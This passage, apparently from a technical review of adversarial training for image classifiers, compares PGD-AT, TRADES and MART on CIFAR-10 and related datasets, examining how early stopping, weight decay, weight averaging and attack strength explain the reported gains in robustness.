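Lowering the learning rate at first improves robust accuracy on both training and test images. After epoch 64, robust accuracy rises 7.6 points on training images but falls 4.5 points on test images. By the end of training, robust accuracy on test images is less than a point higher than before the learning rate was lowered.

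### Other datasets, schedules and network sizes

The same thing happened on SVHN and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) at the CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, and on ImageNet at 4/255.

| Dataset | Robust error, best checkpoint | Robust error, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet result is the largest but also the least reliable. Rice and colleagues further trained a network that another group had released, and its robust error swung widely from epoch to epoch. Its clean error also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5%, which did not happen on CIFAR-10. They also found robust overfitting under the L2 distance, which measures the overall size of a perturbation, although robust error on CIFAR-10 rose only from 28.4% to 31.1%.

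On SVHN the decline began before the learning rate dropped, so the drop can't be the only trigger. Rice and colleagues think the lower starting rate they used there, 0.01, was already small enough for the decline to begin. They also tried four smoother schedules on CIFAR-10. All four led to overfitting, and none produced a best checkpoint as good as that of the schedule with sudden drops.

Larger networks did not solve the problem either. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%, which still left a gap of seven points.

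A short training run can have the same effect as early stopping. When Rice and colleagues trained with the one-step FGSM attack, the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run had a robust error of 53.7%. A 50-epoch run whose learning rate rose and then fell back to zero ended at 53.2% without checkpoint selection. Training for the right number of epochs can therefore give a paper's results the benefit of early stopping, even if the paper doesn't mention it.

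### TRADES also depends on an early checkpoint

Rice and colleagues ran the released TRADES code past its usual stopping point at epoch 76, using two schedules, the original one extended to its full 100 epochs and the 200-epoch one they had used for PGD-AT. They tried each schedule on a wide residual network and a ResNet-18. Robust overfitting appeared in every run except the ResNet-18 on the 100-epoch schedule.

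For TRADES on the wide network, Rice and colleagues report a robust error of 44.1% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end of training, but these figures probably come from different attacks. An evaluation log in the *robust overfitting* repository evaluates both checkpoints with their own ten-step attack. Under that attack the error rises from 45.0% to 50.6%, a loss of 5.6 points of robust accuracy rather than the 6.5 implied by the reported figures. The two checkpoints may also come from separate runs, because the better one in the log is from epoch 76, which is just after the first learning-rate drop in the TRADES schedule but before any drop in the 200-epoch schedule.

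The next table gives robust error for both methods under that ten-step attack.

| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training | Increase | Clean error at best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 points | 13.9% |
| TRADES | 45.0% | 50.6% | 5.6 points | 15.9% |

PGD-AT is 1.8 points better at the best checkpoint, and TRADES is 0.8 points better at the end of training. Both gaps are much smaller than the lead of almost ten points in the TRADES paper. A gap that large appears only when one method stops early and the other does not.

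TRADES does seem to overfit less than PGD-AT, and so does MART. In Zou and colleagues' results, MART lost only 1.2 points between its best and last checkpoints under PGD-20, while PGD-AT lost 3.4. This is a real effect of the objective, but it matters much less to someone who stops training early.

*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, 2021) offers a possible explanation for this overlap. A minimum is flat if small changes to the network's weights barely raise the loss. Stutz found that minima become less flat as robust overfitting sets in, so early stopping yields a flatter one. Training with TRADES or MART also leads to flatter minima. If early stopping and these losses both improve robustness through flatness, their benefits should partly overlap. However, the evidence is correlational and does not establish that flatness causes robustness.

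### PGD-AT with early stopping against TRADES

In their central comparison, Rice and colleagues attacked their best PGD-AT checkpoint with the 20-step PGD attack from the TRADES paper. Its robust error was 42.3%, compared with the 43.4% published for TRADES. Their own attack used half as many steps but was slightly stronger, giving robust errors of 43.2% for PGD-AT and 45.0% for their TRADES network.

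The step size may be one reason for the difference. Twenty steps of 0.003 can move a colour value by at most 15.3 on the 0-to-255 scale, just under the full width of the allowed range. Ten steps of 2 can move it by 20, enough to cross the whole range.

The lead of 1.1 points over the published TRADES figure is too small to show that PGD-AT is better. With 10,000 test images, sampling alone gives each figure a standard error of about 0.5 points. Rice and colleagues report no repeated runs, and their ranges for final errors describe variation over the last five epochs of a single run. Their own best TRADES checkpoint was 0.7 points worse than the published one, a difference more than half the size of the 1.1-point lead.

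The TRADES paper seems to have compared an early-stopped TRADES network with PGD-AT networks that had already overfitted. Both PGD-AT networks had a robust accuracy between 47% and 48%. Rice and colleagues measured a similar 48.6% at the end of training, but their best checkpoint reached 57.7% under the 20-step attack, about ten points higher than the PGD-AT networks in the TRADES paper.

However, early stopping may not explain all of the baseline's improvement. Zou and colleagues' wide PGD-AT network was about as robust at the end of training as Rice and colleagues' network, but early stopping improved it by only 3.4 points, compared with 8.2 for Rice's. Something else in the recipe must therefore affect how good the best checkpoint is. Weight decay is one candidate, and Pang and colleagues include it among the settings that can distort such comparisons.

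### Choosing a checkpoint without the test set

The central comparison is flawed because Rice and colleagues chose the PGD-AT checkpoint by its robust accuracy on the test set. Picking the best of 200 checkpoints this way selects for luck as well as robustness. In the ResNet-18 log above, the first eight checkpoints after the drop averaged 52.2% and the best of them reached 52.6%, so this choice might have added about half a point.

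Rice and colleagues checked the effect of choosing the checkpoint on the test set by training another ResNet-18 with 1,000 training images held out. The checkpoint that did best on the held-out images had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint on the test set. This 0.2-point difference is small next to the 8.2 points that early stopping gained on the wide network. The check is less reassuring for the comparison with TRADES, because the whole gap there is 1.1 points and they did not repeat the check on the larger network used. The published TRADES figure was also the best of its run, so test-set selection probably favoured both methods to some extent.

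### Other remedies for overfitting

If robust overfitting is ordinary overfitting, the usual remedies might prevent it without early stopping. Rice and colleagues tested five of them with PGD-AT on ResNet-18, tuning the main setting of most over a range of values. An L1 or L2 penalty discourages large weights. Cutout hides a square patch of each training image. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The semi-supervised method adds 500,000 images with labels predicted by an ordinary classifier. The table gives robust error.

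| Remedy | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% (chosen checkpoint) |
| L1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| L2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% or 51.4% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

(Two tables in the paper disagree on the final figure for the L2 penalty.)

None of the other remedies for overfitting beat early stopping when they were used without it. Weak penalties did not stop the overfitting, and penalties strong enough to stop it also made the network worse on both training and test images. Adding the L2 penalty, cutout or mixup to early stopping changed the result by at most 0.4 points, which is small enough to be chance.

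Extra images were the only addition that clearly helped, lowering the best robust error by 6.5 points. Early stopping still mattered with the extra images, but for a different reason. The robust error varied by almost ten points between epochs even after training had settled, so the last checkpoint could be good or bad.

These results make the main claim more plausible because they show that early stopping is hard to improve on with standard tools. But all five remedies used the PGD-AT loss, so the results don't show whether a different loss would give further gains beyond early stopping.

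### How closely the comparison matched the two methods

Rice and colleagues say that both methods used a wide residual network with depth 28 and width factor 10, but the depth was almost certainly 34, as in the TRADES paper. The training script in *robust overfitting* builds a network of depth 34, and the evaluation log shows the same script loading the TRADES weights into it, which would fail if the two networks had different shapes. The published conference version still gives the depth as 28.

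The training recipes matched less well. Rice and colleagues trained PGD-AT with their own recipe, which used a weight decay of 0.0005, but changed only the learning-rate schedule in the TRADES code. They did not tune the TRADES penalty weight for the longer schedule. The TRADES code also trains at a radius of 0.031, while their ten-step attack uses 8/255, which slightly favours PGD-AT. The experiment can therefore show that PGD-AT with a good recipe can reach the published TRADES figure, but not that the two objectives are equally good. Gowal and colleagues trained both under one recipe and found a small advantage for TRADES.

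Both attacks were also short by present standards, so part of the 1.1-point lead could be due to obscurity. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests released networks with AutoAttack, lists Rice and colleagues' PGD-AT network at 53.42% robust accuracy and TRADES at 53.08%. These scores don't confirm the tie, because the PGD-AT network is the double-width version. In Rice and colleagues' tests, doubling the width added 1.4 points under PGD-10. If it added the same under AutoAttack, PGD-AT at the normal width would score about 52.0%, roughly a point below TRADES. Even this rough estimate would put early-stopped PGD-AT about eight points above the original baseline's 44.04%. The stronger attack therefore supports the finding that the old baseline was too weak, but it doesn't settle whether PGD-AT or TRADES is more robust.

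### From TRADES to "virtually all" improvements

Rice and colleagues extend their claim beyond TRADES to three methods they did not rerun, namely logit pairing, feature denoising (which adds filtering layers to the network) and a method that reconstructs images from randomly masked copies. They argue that because TRADES had the best published result, a baseline that matches it also matches the rest. That holds for the published figures, but it doesn't show whether any of these methods would improve on PGD-AT if both stopped early.

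They did not test MART either. In Zou and colleagues' table, MART still leads PGD-AT when both use their best checkpoint, so early stopping alone can't explain the lead. A weak baseline might still explain most of it, since MART's best figure is only 0.9 points above the 57.7% that Rice and colleagues got from plain PGD-AT under their version of a 20-step attack.

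## The case that a small advantage remains

Rice and colleagues compared their own PGD-AT network with a published TRADES figure, which left open how the two losses compare when both get the same training and stop early. Gowal and colleagues ran that comparison and found TRADES about one point ahead. They present this as a correction to Rice and colleagues, but the two groups agree that most of the 9.57-point gap in the TRADES paper disappears. A one-point lead is less than an eighth of that gap.

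### Three losses in one pipeline

All three losses used the WRN-28-10 network and the common recipe with early stopping. The learning rate started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold halfway through training and again at three quarters. For the final test, Gowal and colleagues chained three attacks. Two were versions of the self-adjusting PGD in AutoAttack, each with five restarts of 100 steps. The third, MultiTargeted, targets each wrong class in turn and had ten restarts of 200 steps. On two published networks, the chain's result was within 0.06 points of AutoAttack's.

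They also trained models with each loss using 500,000 extra images, which were drawn from a larger collection and labelled by an ordinary classifier. Half of every batch came from CIFAR-10 and half from the extra images.

| Accuracy | PGD-AT | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, CIFAR-10 alone | 50.80 ± 0.23% | 51.91% | 51.93% |
| Clean, CIFAR-10 alone | 84.85 ± 1.20% | 82.74% | 80.51% |
| Robust, with extra images | 58.41 ± 0.25% | 59.45% | 58.25% |
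| Clean, with extra images | 90.93 ± 0.25% | 88.36% | 90.45% |

TRADES leads PGD-AT by 1.11 points without the extra images and by 1.04 points with them. On CIFAR-10 alone, MART does as well as TRADES but has lower clean accuracy. With the extra images, MART is 0.16 points below PGD-AT, a difference smaller than the spread between repeated PGD-AT runs. Gowal and colleagues conclude that TRADES improves on PGD-AT in both settings and that MART does not. They add that MART networks tended to look more robust under short attacks than they were.

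### How firm the one-point lead is

The PGD-AT figure is the mean of ten networks, while the TRADES and MART figures each come from the better of two networks on the held-out images, so the comparison favors TRADES and MART.

This second chance adds little to the TRADES score. Suppose that ±0.23 is a standard deviation and that TRADES varies as much between runs as PGD-AT does. The better of two networks then beats the mean by 0.56 standard deviations on average, or 0.13 points. The gain is that large only if selection on the held-out images always picks the better network, and with only 1,024 images it often won't. Subtracting 0.13 points leaves a lead of 0.98, about four times the run-to-run spread. Luck in training is therefore unlikely to explain the lead, although one TRADES result can't show how much TRADES varies between runs.

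It is harder to rule out luck in the test images. The spread between runs does not capture it, because every network faces the same 10,000 images. What matters is how many of those images the two methods disagree on, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, provide a rough answer. They trained ResNet-18 networks with PGD-AT, TRADES, MART and a fourth method, and attacked each with PGD-10. On more than 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the attack beat either all four networks or none of them. Any two methods therefore disagreed on fewer than 20% of the images, so the standard error of the gap between them is at most

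$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0045,$$

or 0.45 points. If the same limit holds for the larger network and the stronger attacks, the TRADES lead is at least 2.5 standard errors. That is fairly good evidence for a real difference. The similar lead with extra training images adds less than it seems to, because Gowal and colleagues measured it on the same test images.

### Which part of TRADES helps

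TRADES changes both the loss used to search for a perturbation and the loss used to update the weights. To separate their effects, Gowal and colleagues combined the PGD-AT and TRADES update losses with three search losses: the cross-entropy of PGD-AT, the KL divergence of TRADES and a margin loss like that of the CW attack.

In the table, "PGD-40" is a 40-step attack on the margin loss, and "strong" is the full chain of attacks.

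| Update loss | Search loss | Clean | PGD-40 | Strong | Strong, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | Cross-entropy (standard PGD-AT) | 84.85% | 53.87% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| PGD-AT | KL | 88.21% | 50.67% | 48.53% | 56.89% |
| PGD-AT | Margin | 85.12% | 54.72% | 48.79% | 55.18% |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01% | 54.19% | 52.76% | 58.98% |
| TRADES | KL (standard TRADES) | 82.74% | 53.85% | 51.91% | 59.45% |
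| TRADES | Margin | 81.60% | 54.47% | 51.28% | 57.82% |

For any given search loss, the TRADES update gives higher robust accuracy under the strong attacks, with or without extra images. With the cross-entropy search, its lead on CIFAR-10 without extra images is 1.96 points. This comparison suits readers who count the search as part of the recipe, and it favours TRADES more than the 1.11-point gap between the two standard methods.

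On CIFAR-10 alone, the KL search lowers robust accuracy compared with the cross-entropy search, by 2.27 points with the PGD-AT update and 0.85 with the TRADES update. This is probably because the KL search ignores the true label. If the network mistakes a dog for a cat, the cross-entropy search makes "dog" even less probable. The KL search only moves the prediction away from "cat", and may move it towards "dog", which gives the network an easier image to learn from. That would also fit the unusually high clean accuracy (88.21%) of the network trained with the KL search and the PGD-AT update.

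With the extra images, the TRADES update adds only 0.57 points under the cross-entropy search, about twice the run-to-run spread, and switching to the KL search adds another 0.47. So the update loss accounts for perhaps only half of the gain when data is plentiful, compared with all of it when data is scarce.

The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two parts of the TRADES update, the cross-entropy on clean images and the penalty on changed predictions. Training a network with cross-entropy on both clean and altered images would have helped to separate them. Zhang and colleagues did retrain a network with an older loss whose extra term used the true label in place of the clean prediction. It did much worse than TRADES, which is some reason to credit the penalty.

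These results may also explain part of the disagreement with Rice and colleagues. Standard PGD-AT and standard TRADES are level under the 40-step attack, at 53.87% and 53.85%. Under the stronger attacks, PGD-AT loses 3.07 points and TRADES loses 1.94, which leaves TRADES 1.11 points ahead. Rice and colleagues relied on attacks of 10 and 20 steps, so they could easily have missed a lead of this size. The problem is more extreme with the margin search. Combined with the PGD-AT update, it produces the highest accuracy under the 40-step attack but loses 5.93 points under the stronger attacks, which Gowal and colleagues take as a sign of gradient masking.

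### Weight averaging helps PGD-AT about as much

A change to the recipe can improve PGD-AT by a similar amount. Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network's weights, $\theta'$, and after every update moves it slightly towards the current weights $\theta$:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta.$$

The final evaluation uses the averaged copy. The decay rate $\tau$ sets how many recent updates the average covers. At $\tau = 0.9975$, it covers roughly the last 400 updates, or about one epoch of CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128.

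Gowal and colleagues report a gain of 1.41 points for PGD-AT, compared with 1.11 for TRADES. The PGD-AT figure is for a decay rate of 0.999. A rate of 0.9975 did slightly better, reaching 52.31%, a gain of 1.51 points. They tried nine rates, so some of the gain could come from picking the best, but the three highest rates all gave between 52.10% and 52.31%, which makes a lucky pick unlikely. Clean accuracy stayed the same, at 84.62% for the 0.999 setting, whereas the TRADES network's was about two points below the PGD-AT average.

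With the extra images, weight averaging is less reliable. The best rate raised robust accuracy by 0.73 points, less than TRADES did, and the highest rate lowered it by 1.25 points.

Part of the benefit may come from easier early stopping. The averaged network stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so checkpoint selection is less likely to miss that peak.

If TRADES and weight averaging improved robustness in the same way, using both would gain little over using one. Gowal and colleagues trained a larger network, WRN-34-20, with TRADES, weight averaging, a smoother activation function and batches of 512. It reached 56.82% accuracy under their strong attacks, 3.91 points above plain PGD-AT on the same architecture. On the smaller network, the four changes had added 1.11, 1.41, 0.60 and 0.88 points when tested separately, a total of 4.00. The gains seem to add up almost completely, which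 suggests that TRADES contributes something that weight averaging does not. This evidence is indirect, and a run with everything except TRADES would have been much better.

The TRADES gain is still real, but it is smaller than the gain from weight averaging. A paper that used weight averaging with a new loss but not with the PGD-AT baseline could therefore report a gain larger than the true TRADES advantage, even if the loss contributed nothing. Training PGD-AT at a slightly larger radius is also enough to bring it within 0.1 points of TRADES.

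### Matched results from Stutz, and the role of flatness

Stutz trained a much wider range of methods on ResNet-18, for 150 epochs each, with seven attack steps in PGD-AT and a penalty weight of 6 for TRADES and MART. The paper gives the baseline's weight decay as 0.005 but lists a separate network with that value and different results, so the baseline probably used 0.0005. Early stopping used 500 test images, and AutoAttack ran on a different 1,000. The table shows accuracies converted from the errors reported in the paper.

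| Method | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, end of training | Clean, end of training | Loss increase when weights change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 45.4% | 37.2% | 79.8% | 1.21 |
| TRADES | 46.6% | 43.3% | 78.3% | 0.57 |
| MART | 45.3% | 39.0% | 78.5% | 0.73 |
| PGD-AT with weight averaging | 47.0% | 40.0% | 80.4% | 1.28 |

At the end of training, TRADES leads PGD-AT by 6.1 points. With early stopping, its lead falls to 1.2 points, close to the 1.11 that Gowal and colleagues found, and MART's lead disappears. Weight averaging again does slightly better than TRADES. This ranking matches the one in the larger study. But with 1,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so these results alone could not establish a one-point gain.

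The lead also depends on the penalty weight. At the best checkpoint, TRADES reached 40.4% with a weight of 1, 45.1% with 3, 46.6% with 6 and 47.0% with 9. With a weight of 1, TRADES was five points worse than PGD-AT. MART did not exceed 45.3% at any of the four weights.

The last column of the table measures flatness. Stutz changes the network's weights at random, attacks the changed network, and records how much the loss under attack goes up on average:

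$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta+\nu,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big] - \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y).$$

The random change $\nu$ can be up to half as large as the weights in each layer. Because this limit is relative, rescaling a layer does not make the network look flatter. A small increase in the loss means a flat minimum. Across all the trained networks, this measure had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss under attack. A second measure, which uses the most damaging change in the weights instead of a random one, had a correlation of only 0.54 and varied a lot when Stutz retrained the same baseline.

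Flatness is a plausible explanation for the large gap at the end of training, where the TRADES network is both flatter and more robust than the PGD-AT one. It is less convincing for the gap of about one point that survives early stopping. MART's minimum is much flatter than PGD-AT's, yet its best checkpoint is no more robust. Weight averaging has the best early-stopped result of the four methods, and its minimum is about as sharp as PGD-AT's. (The flatness figures are from the end of training, so they describe different checkpoints from the early-stopped accuracies.)

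The correlation also concerns the loss under attack, which can fall without any change in the number of mistakes. A network that assigns equal probability to each of ten classes has a loss of 2.3. By the end of training, the PGD-AT network's loss under attack was 3.91, worse than guessing, because its wrong answers were highly confident. MART cut this to 2.58 but raised robust accuracy by only 1.8 points. Stutz notes that lowering the loss while it is still above 2.3 mostly makes wrong answers less confident and has little effect on accuracy.

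MART's rationale is that misclassified training images need special treatment. Zou and colleagues found that robust accuracy dropped drastically when they stopped perturbing a fixed set of these images. Stutz tried a similar change, leaving misclassified images unperturbed throughout training, and the best checkpoint's robust accuracy fell only from 45.4% to 43.6%. The two experiments chose their images differently, and the 1.8-point drop is close to the noise, but Stutz's result gives little support to MART's rationale.

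### Baselines retrained in 2025 and 2026

More recent papers retrain models with all three losses as baselines for a new method. *Robust Alignment* has the fullest set of results, with three runs of every method. Each run lasts 110 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005, and the learning rate drops only at epochs 100 and 105, which leaves little time for robust overfitting. The final test uses the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-10.

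*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) reports the same clean and AutoAttack figures for the ResNet-18 baselines, to two decimals. The two papers share a first author, so these figures count as one experiment. The last row of the table, which gives clean accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy, comes from Wang and Liu. The L2 rows use a radius of 128/255.

| Data and network | PGD-AT | TRADES | MART |
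|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92 / 46.74 ± 0.37% | 79.67 / 47.62 ± 0.17% | 77.93 / 46.70 ± 0.33% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 87.49 / 50.96 ± 0.26% | 85.35 / 51.88 ± 0.18% | 82.78 / 50.89 ± 0.29% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56 / 25.02 ± 0.19% | 55.39 / 24.51 ± 0.21% | 49.83 / 25.00 ± 0.22% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 59.95 / 27.27 ± 0.20% | 59.51 / 27.71 ± 0.42% | 56.84 / 27.97 ± 0.26% |
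| CIFAR-10, L2, ResNet-18 | 87.76 / 66.36 ± 0.37% | 83.99 / 65.93 ± 0.30% | 84.09 / 66.28 ± 0.27% |
| CIFAR-100, L2, ResNet-18 | 65.00 / 39.27% | 61.25 / 40.15% | 60.08 / 39.85% |

On CIFAR-10 at the usual L-infinity radius, TRADES leads PGD-AT by 0.88 points on the small network and 0.92 on the large one. Gowal and colleagues used different code and a different schedule, but their results for the large network differ from these by only 0.16 points for PGD-AT and 0.03 for TRADES. MART is a full point lower than in their study and no better than PGD-AT on either network. Under PGD-10, MART would have looked like the best of the three, 2.66 points ahead of PGD-AT on the large network.

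Both papers propose methods that compete with these losses, so their authors have a reason to accept weak baselines. This matters less for comparing PGD-AT with TRADES, since neither is the method they are promoting. The close match with the earlier figures is also reassuring, because an undertrained PGD-AT baseline would probably have scored well below 50.80%.

The TRADES advantage looks less general in the other rows. On CIFAR-100, TRADES is 0.51 points behind PGD-AT with ResNet-18 and 0.44 ahead with the wide network. Under the L2 distance, it is 0.43 behind on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 ahead on CIFAR-100. MART has its best result on CIFAR-100 with the wide network, where it gains 0.70 points in robust accuracy and loses 3.11 in clean accuracy. The penalty weight was 6 throughout, a value that Zhang and colleagues and Zou and colleagues had used on CIFAR-10, so tuning it for each row might help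 both losses. But these results give little reason to expect a gain from TRADES when applying the standard settings to a new dataset or threat model.

Wang and Liu's own method provides some further evidence on the role of the objective. It penalizes logits for changing at an uneven rate along the path from the clean image to the altered one. Adding this penalty to PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 48.00%, with clean accuracy at 83.20%. Adding it to TRADES left robust accuracy slightly lower, at 47.47%. If these results replicate, a different penalty can give PGD-AT at least as much robustness as the TRADES penalty does, and the effects of the two penalties largely overlap.

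## How much training settings move the result

Under matched settings on CIFAR-10, TRADES beats PGD-AT by about one point. Pang and colleagues found that raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005, both common values, adds about three points to either method. They set out to explain why the PGD-AT network of Rice and colleagues was more robust than the original one of Mądry and colleagues even at the end of training, a difference that early stopping could not account for.

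### The settings behind 21 methods

Of the 21 methods Pang and colleagues surveyed, nine used a weight decay of 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001. They think 0.0002 spread from the code of Mądry and colleagues, since 0.0005 is more common elsewhere in deep learning. Fourteen methods started with a learning rate of 0.1, and the rest used values from 0.01 to 0.3. Eleven used batches of 128 images. Only three of the 21, the original PGD-AT and two later methods, matched one another in every column of the survey. A paper that copied another method's published result was therefore nearly always comparing methods trained with different settings.

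### What each setting is worth

Pang and colleagues trained models with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, changing one setting at a time. Their default recipe uses a weight decay of 0.0005, a batch size of 128, and 110 epochs with learning-rate drops at epochs 100 and 105. Models trained with it reached 48.51% accuracy under AutoAttack on ResNet-18 and 52.19% on WRN-34-10. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to or subtracted from AutoAttack accuracy.

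| Change from the default | ResNet-18 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 0.0002 | not tabulated | −3.47 |
| Weight decay of 0.0001 | not tabulated | −5.76 |
| Adam optimiser instead of SGD with momentum | −4.47 | −5.67 |
| AdamW optimiser | −6.12 | −6.40 |
| Ending the training attack early | −1.91 to −2.55 | −2.00 to −2.75 |
| Label smoothing, 0.1 to 0.4 | +0.25 to +0.73 | +0.51 to +0.81 |
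| Softplus activation instead of ReLU | not tabulated | +0.51 |
| "Eval" batch normalisation in the training attack | +0.24 | −0.26 |
| Warm-up of the learning rate or the radius | −0.03 to −0.39 | −0.06 to −0.49 |

The optimiser has the largest effect, but it rarely distorts comparisons because nearly every method uses SGD with momentum (plain gradient steps that keep some of the previous step's direction). These tests used only one starting learning rate for Adam and AdamW, which adapt the step size for each weight, so better tuning might narrow their gap with SGD.

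Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the true class to the others. This can cause gradient masking, so the gain is less certain than it looks in the table. On ResNet-18, a smoothing level of 0.2 added 0.69 points under AutoAttack but only 0.35 under a 1,000-step PGD attack on the margin loss. Gowal and colleagues tried label smoothing when training with extra images and saw no improvement.

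Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, the usual activation function, which sets negative inputs to zero. Using Softplus with TRADES added 1.39 points on ResNet-18 but only 0.08 on WRN-34-10, so it seems to help smaller networks more. The wider comparison of eight activation functions doesn't have matched settings, because four of them did so badly with the default weight decay that Pang and colleagues used a tenth of it for those four.

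The batch-normalisation mode, which differs between the TRADES and PGD-AT code, hardly affects the robustness of PGD-AT. Across six architectures, switching to "eval" mode changed accuracy under AutoAttack by between −0.34 and +0.24 points. It raised clean accuracy in all six, by 0.9 to 1.9 points.

Sridhar, Sokolsky and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Neural Network Robustness via Persistency of Excitation*, changed only the starting learning rate. For TRADES on WRN-34-10, their formula gave about 0.13 instead of 0.1, and average accuracy under AutoAttack over five runs rose from 52.12% to 52.56%. The 0.44-point gain is small, but it is nearly half the usual TRADES lead over PGD training.

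### Batch size may be weight decay in disguise

Batch size also affects robust accuracy, but mostly when the learning rate isn't adjusted to match. On WRN-34-10, with the learning rate left at 0.1, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 56.60% with batches of 128 to 50.17% with batches of 512. Most of that drop disappeared when Pang and colleagues raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size.

A rough calculation suggests why. At each update, weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay. Larger batches mean fewer updates per epoch, so the total shrinkage in an epoch is proportional to

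$$\frac{\text{learning rate} \times \text{weight decay}}{\text{batch size}}.$$

The next table sorts the WRN-34-10 results by this quantity, with the default recipe set to 1.

| Recipe | Relative shrinkage per epoch | PGD-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 1 | 56.60% |
| Batch 256, learning rate 0.2 | 1 | 56.09% |
| Batch 512, learning rate 0.4 | 1 | 55.49% |
| Batch 256, learning rate 0.1 | 0.5 | 52.90% |
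| Weight decay 0.0002 | 0.4 | 52.08% |
| Batch 512, learning rate 0.1 | 0.25 | 50.17% |
| Weight decay 0.0001 | 0.2 | 49.45% |

Robust accuracy falls steadily with the shrinkage, whichever setting causes it. Batches of 64 fit this pattern less well, reaching only 54.86% with the learning rate halved to keep the shrinkage at 1. Fewer or smaller updates could also do some harm themselves. But the pattern is a good reason to check the learning rate and batch size when comparing weight decay values between papers. The weight decay of 0.0035 in some of the MART paper's comparisons is less extreme than it looks, because the learning rate was only 0.01. At the usual rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.00035 would shrink the weights equally fast.

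### Weight decay against the objective

Pang and colleagues also retrained TRADES at both common values of weight decay, so we can compare the effect of the loss with that of the training settings. The results below are for WRN-34-10 under AutoAttack, with a radius of 8/255 and "train" batch normalisation for both methods.

| | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 | Gain from weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
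| PGD-AT | 48.72% | 52.19% | 3.47 |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% | 2.89 |
| Gain from TRADES | 2.22 | 1.64 | |

TRADES beats PGD-AT by 2.2 points at a weight decay of 0.0002 and by 1.6 points at 0.0005. Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 adds 3.5 points with PGD-AT and 2.9 with TRADES. Comparing the two losses at different weight decays would therefore misstate the gap between them. TRADES at 0.0005 would look 5.1 points better than PGD-AT at 0.0002, while TRADES at 0.0002 would look 1.3 points worse than PGD-AT at 0.0005.

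The next table repeats the calculation with a weaker attack and with WRN-34-20, which is twice as wide. Each entry is the TRADES lead in points.

| Network and attack | Both at 0.0002 | Both at 0.0005 | TRADES 0.0005, PGD-AT 0.0002 | TRADES 0.0002, PGD-AT 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, AutoAttack | 2.22 | 1.64 | 5.11 | −1.25 |
| WRN-34-10, PGD-10 | 2.52 | 0.81 | 5.33 | −2.00 |
| WRN-34-20, AutoAttack | 2.15 | 0.96 | 5.19 | −2.08 |
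| WRN-34-20, PGD-10 | 2.47 | −0.17 | 6.01 | −3.71 |

On the wider network with the better weight decay, TRADES beats plain PGD training by about one point under AutoAttack, close to the 1.11 points that Gowal and colleagues measured on WRN-28-10. This lead disappears under the PGD-10 attack. On ResNet-18, TRADES leads by only 0.45 points under AutoAttack.

The last column has the same weight decay mismatch as the comparison by Rice and colleagues, who ran the TRADES code with its original setting of 0.0002. PGD-AT led by 1.8 points in their comparison, and the same pairing here gives it a 2.0-point lead under PGD-10, so their result is about what one would expect even if TRADES is the better loss. Weight decay can't explain the gap of almost ten points in the TRADES paper, however, because both networks there used 0.0002.

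Weight decay may also explain why early stopping helped the PGD-AT baseline in the MART paper so little. That baseline's best checkpoint reached 52.68% accuracy under PGD-20. Pang and colleagues got a similar 52.08% under PGD-10 with a weight decay of 0.0002, but 56.60% with 0.0005.

Most of these figures come from single training runs. The exception is TRADES on WRN-34-10 with a weight decay of 0.0005 and "eval" batch normalisation, which Pang and colleagues trained five times. The standard deviation was 0.10 points at a radius of 8/255 and 0.24 at 0.031. If it is 0.24 for every network, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.34 points. The effects of weight decay and the TRADES lead on WRN-34-10 are both far larger than that. The fall in that lead from 2.22 to 1.64 points involves four runs and could easily be chance. The lead falls by 1.19 points on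 WRN-34-20, which is less likely to be chance.

Pang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy for each network, which adds some uncertainty because it may not be the best under AutoAttack, especially if the network resists short attacks through gradient masking. Their learning-rate schedule also favors the higher weight decay, because networks with a lower one start to overfit before the drop at epoch 100. Sridhar and colleagues trained TRADES with the original weight decay and a drop at epoch 75, and their five-run average of 52.12% is 0.58 points above the corresponding single run by Pang and colleagues. The five-run average at the higher weight decay is 53.94%, so the gain from raising weight decay is about 1.8 points. This is smaller than the gain in the table but still larger than the TRADES lead over PGD-AT in most matched comparisons.

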